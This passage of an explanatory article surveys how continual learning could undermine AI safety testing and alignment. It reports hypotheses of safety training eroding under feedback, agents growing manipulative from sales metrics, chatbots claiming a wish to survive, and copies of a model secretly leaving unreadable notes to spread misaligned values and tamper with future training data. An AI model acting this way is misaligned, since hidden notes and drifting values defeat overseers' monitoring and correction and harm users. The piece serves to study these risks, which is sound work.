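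Knoche compares this with reinforcement learning on reasoning, which many people credit with speeding up progress in 2024. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months over six years, but from 2024 it seemed to double every four to five. Doubling every four and a half months multiplies the length by about 40 over two years, compared with about 11 at the earlier rate. A similar acceleration from continual learning would leave much less time to prepare, even without an overnight jump.

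One of Knoche's readers replied that the stock of resources lacks suitable training data. Books and documents seldom record someone trying, failing, getting feedback and improving, so a model can't easily learn from them how to learn over a long period. A developer would have to collect such records or design a system that learned this way from the start. The reply is convincing for public data, but the companies' own logs of agents at work contain many failures and corrections. Patel also expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. The update methods that work on small models may also fail at full scale.

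A long wait for a breakthrough carries its own danger, because the breakthrough will have more computing power behind it if fixed-weight systems finance and build far more data centres in the meantime. Nesov worries that people will then scale up a new method they don't fully understand, using all the hardware that language models have paid for. He thinks it might be safer if capable and reasonably well-aligned AI systems managed the change themselves. That depends on the systems staying aligned during a great industrial expansion, which he considers only somewhat plausible.

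In the near term, however, Nesov thinks a weak form of continual learning might serve as a warning. If models learned on the job just well enough to replace many workers, the public and politicians would pay more attention before the models became much more dangerous. One critic objected that even weak continual learning would let models carry out much longer tasks. Another doubted that politicians would notice one technical advance among so many.

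### Testing a model that keeps changing

It is partly true that a model is safer if it doesn't learn, because users then get the model that the developer tested. Chan (2026) points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that safety reports on new models depend on this. Testers try to provoke harmful answers, measure dangerous abilities and publish the results, and these tests are too expensive to repeat constantly. The reinforcement learning that developers use to make a model helpful and harmless is also too expensive to redo after every small update.

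How serious this is depends on the number of models and how often they change. Chan imagines that each company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce

500 × 60 × 24 = 720,000 versions a day

Cursor's five-hour cycle is much easier to manage, because it produces only one new version at a time.

A model's behaviour could get worse without anyone attacking it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses the example of a coding assistant that refuses to explain how to break into a system. Some users insist they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will learn to answer them. The rare criminal who tells the same story is also satisfied with the answer,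 so the assistant never gets feedback that it made a mistake.

Ordinary fine-tuning already causes problems like this. Chan cites research in which harmless, widely used training data weakened a model's safety training. In another of her examples, training on a small collection of web text turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from an assistant back into something like a model that only continues text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) traces much of the damage to examples with high gradients, which change the weights most. Leaving them out preserved far more of the safety training, and the models' task performance remained competitive. But those examples may often be the most surprising ones, which a model learning a new job may need most.

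Repeating the tests may also fail because a model that learns from them may learn to pass them without becoming safer. As one alternative, Chan suggests testing for patterns that should hold even if the facts change. Traffic laws may be different in 2030, for instance, but a self-driving car should still obey them equally well by day and by night. Developers can also run a separate program that checks the model's activations for signs of harmful behaviour while it is in use. Chan thinks these methods might still work but probably won't be enough, and nobody has yet applied them to continual learning. The Oxford researchers would like to check directly whether the parts of a network that produce refusals are still intact, but current methods assume that the network doesn't change.

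### Values that change with experience

A model's behavior can also change because it learns something about the world. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killing animals. The child may have cared about animals all along, but the new fact changes what that concern requires. Similarly, an agent that is supposed to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people. It would then apply the same rule very differently. Developers can't easily block such lessons, because an agent has to learn new facts to do its job.

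An agent that learns on the job may pick up bad habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) gives the example of people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Similarly, an agent that learned from its sales figures could become more manipulative. Today developers choose the training tasks and can finish with safety training. With online learning, the agent would keep learning from its work afterward, so safety training would no longer come last unless the developer kept repeating it.

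There is still little evidence of lasting changes in values. Herd mentions chatbots that began to claim they were self-aware and wanted to survive, possibly in part because of ChatGPT's memory, but he calls such signals noisy and had not tried to reproduce them. He proposes giving simple agents a memory and observing how their beliefs develop in simulated environments. Some changes in values could be improvements, since people often improve their values by thinking about them.

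### Lessons that spread between copies

When copies of a model share what they learn, a mistake in one session can reach all of them. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, thinks that values that aim at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because a copy with such values has a reason to pass them on. In his example, a copy dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and secretly leaves a note in a form people can't read to make later copies care about this too. After enough notes, the copies might care so much that they tamper with the training data of future models.

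Whether this happens depends on how persuasive the notes are. If each affected session influences two later ones on average, one session leads to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, affected sessions in the tenth round. If the average is only half a session, the idea soon dies out. A test before release could easily miss this spread, because months of notes that build on one another are hard to reproduce. Mallen calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear example when he wrote in 2025. He suggests giving groups of copies separate memories, periodically returning to an earlier state, and using a copy without memory to monitor the others. The monitor would be harder to corrupt, but it might lack the background to recognise a harmful action.

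### Problems that notes already raise

Most of these problems do not depend on weight updates. Herd argues that existing memory systems would be enough to cause some of them if agents used those systems to direct their own learning. A note can contain a new belief about who counts as a person, and several agents can read it if they share a file. Tests of a model with an empty memory may also be poor predictors of how it behaves after six months of notes.

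The main advantage of notes is that safety training isn't lost through catastrophic forgetting, because the weights that hold it don't change. A harmful note is also easier to fix once somebody has found it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. But notes are riskier in one respect, because if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent or a thief can copy them and start the same personality elsewhere without stealing the model's weights.

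Weight updates after release would also make it less effective for developers to leave dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, out of the training data. A fixed-weight model can still read this material in its context, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* assumes that it can take in and combine only a limited amount. A model that kept learning could absorb much more, and an attacker could present the material in small pieces that a filter would not recognise. If the model stored what it learned in readable notes instead, the filter could at least check what it had kept.

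Both kinds of learning could help with safety too. People can inspect written memories as well as the model's reasoning, and an honest system can explain its actions better if it remembers them. A developer that found a fault could correct it quickly instead of waiting for the next model.

According to the same 2026 post, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model whose weights can change without limit in ways that nobody can read. They might instead use such models internally for difficult research and release snapshots with fixed weights that had passed testing. Their own researchers would then be working with models that had changed since they were last tested.
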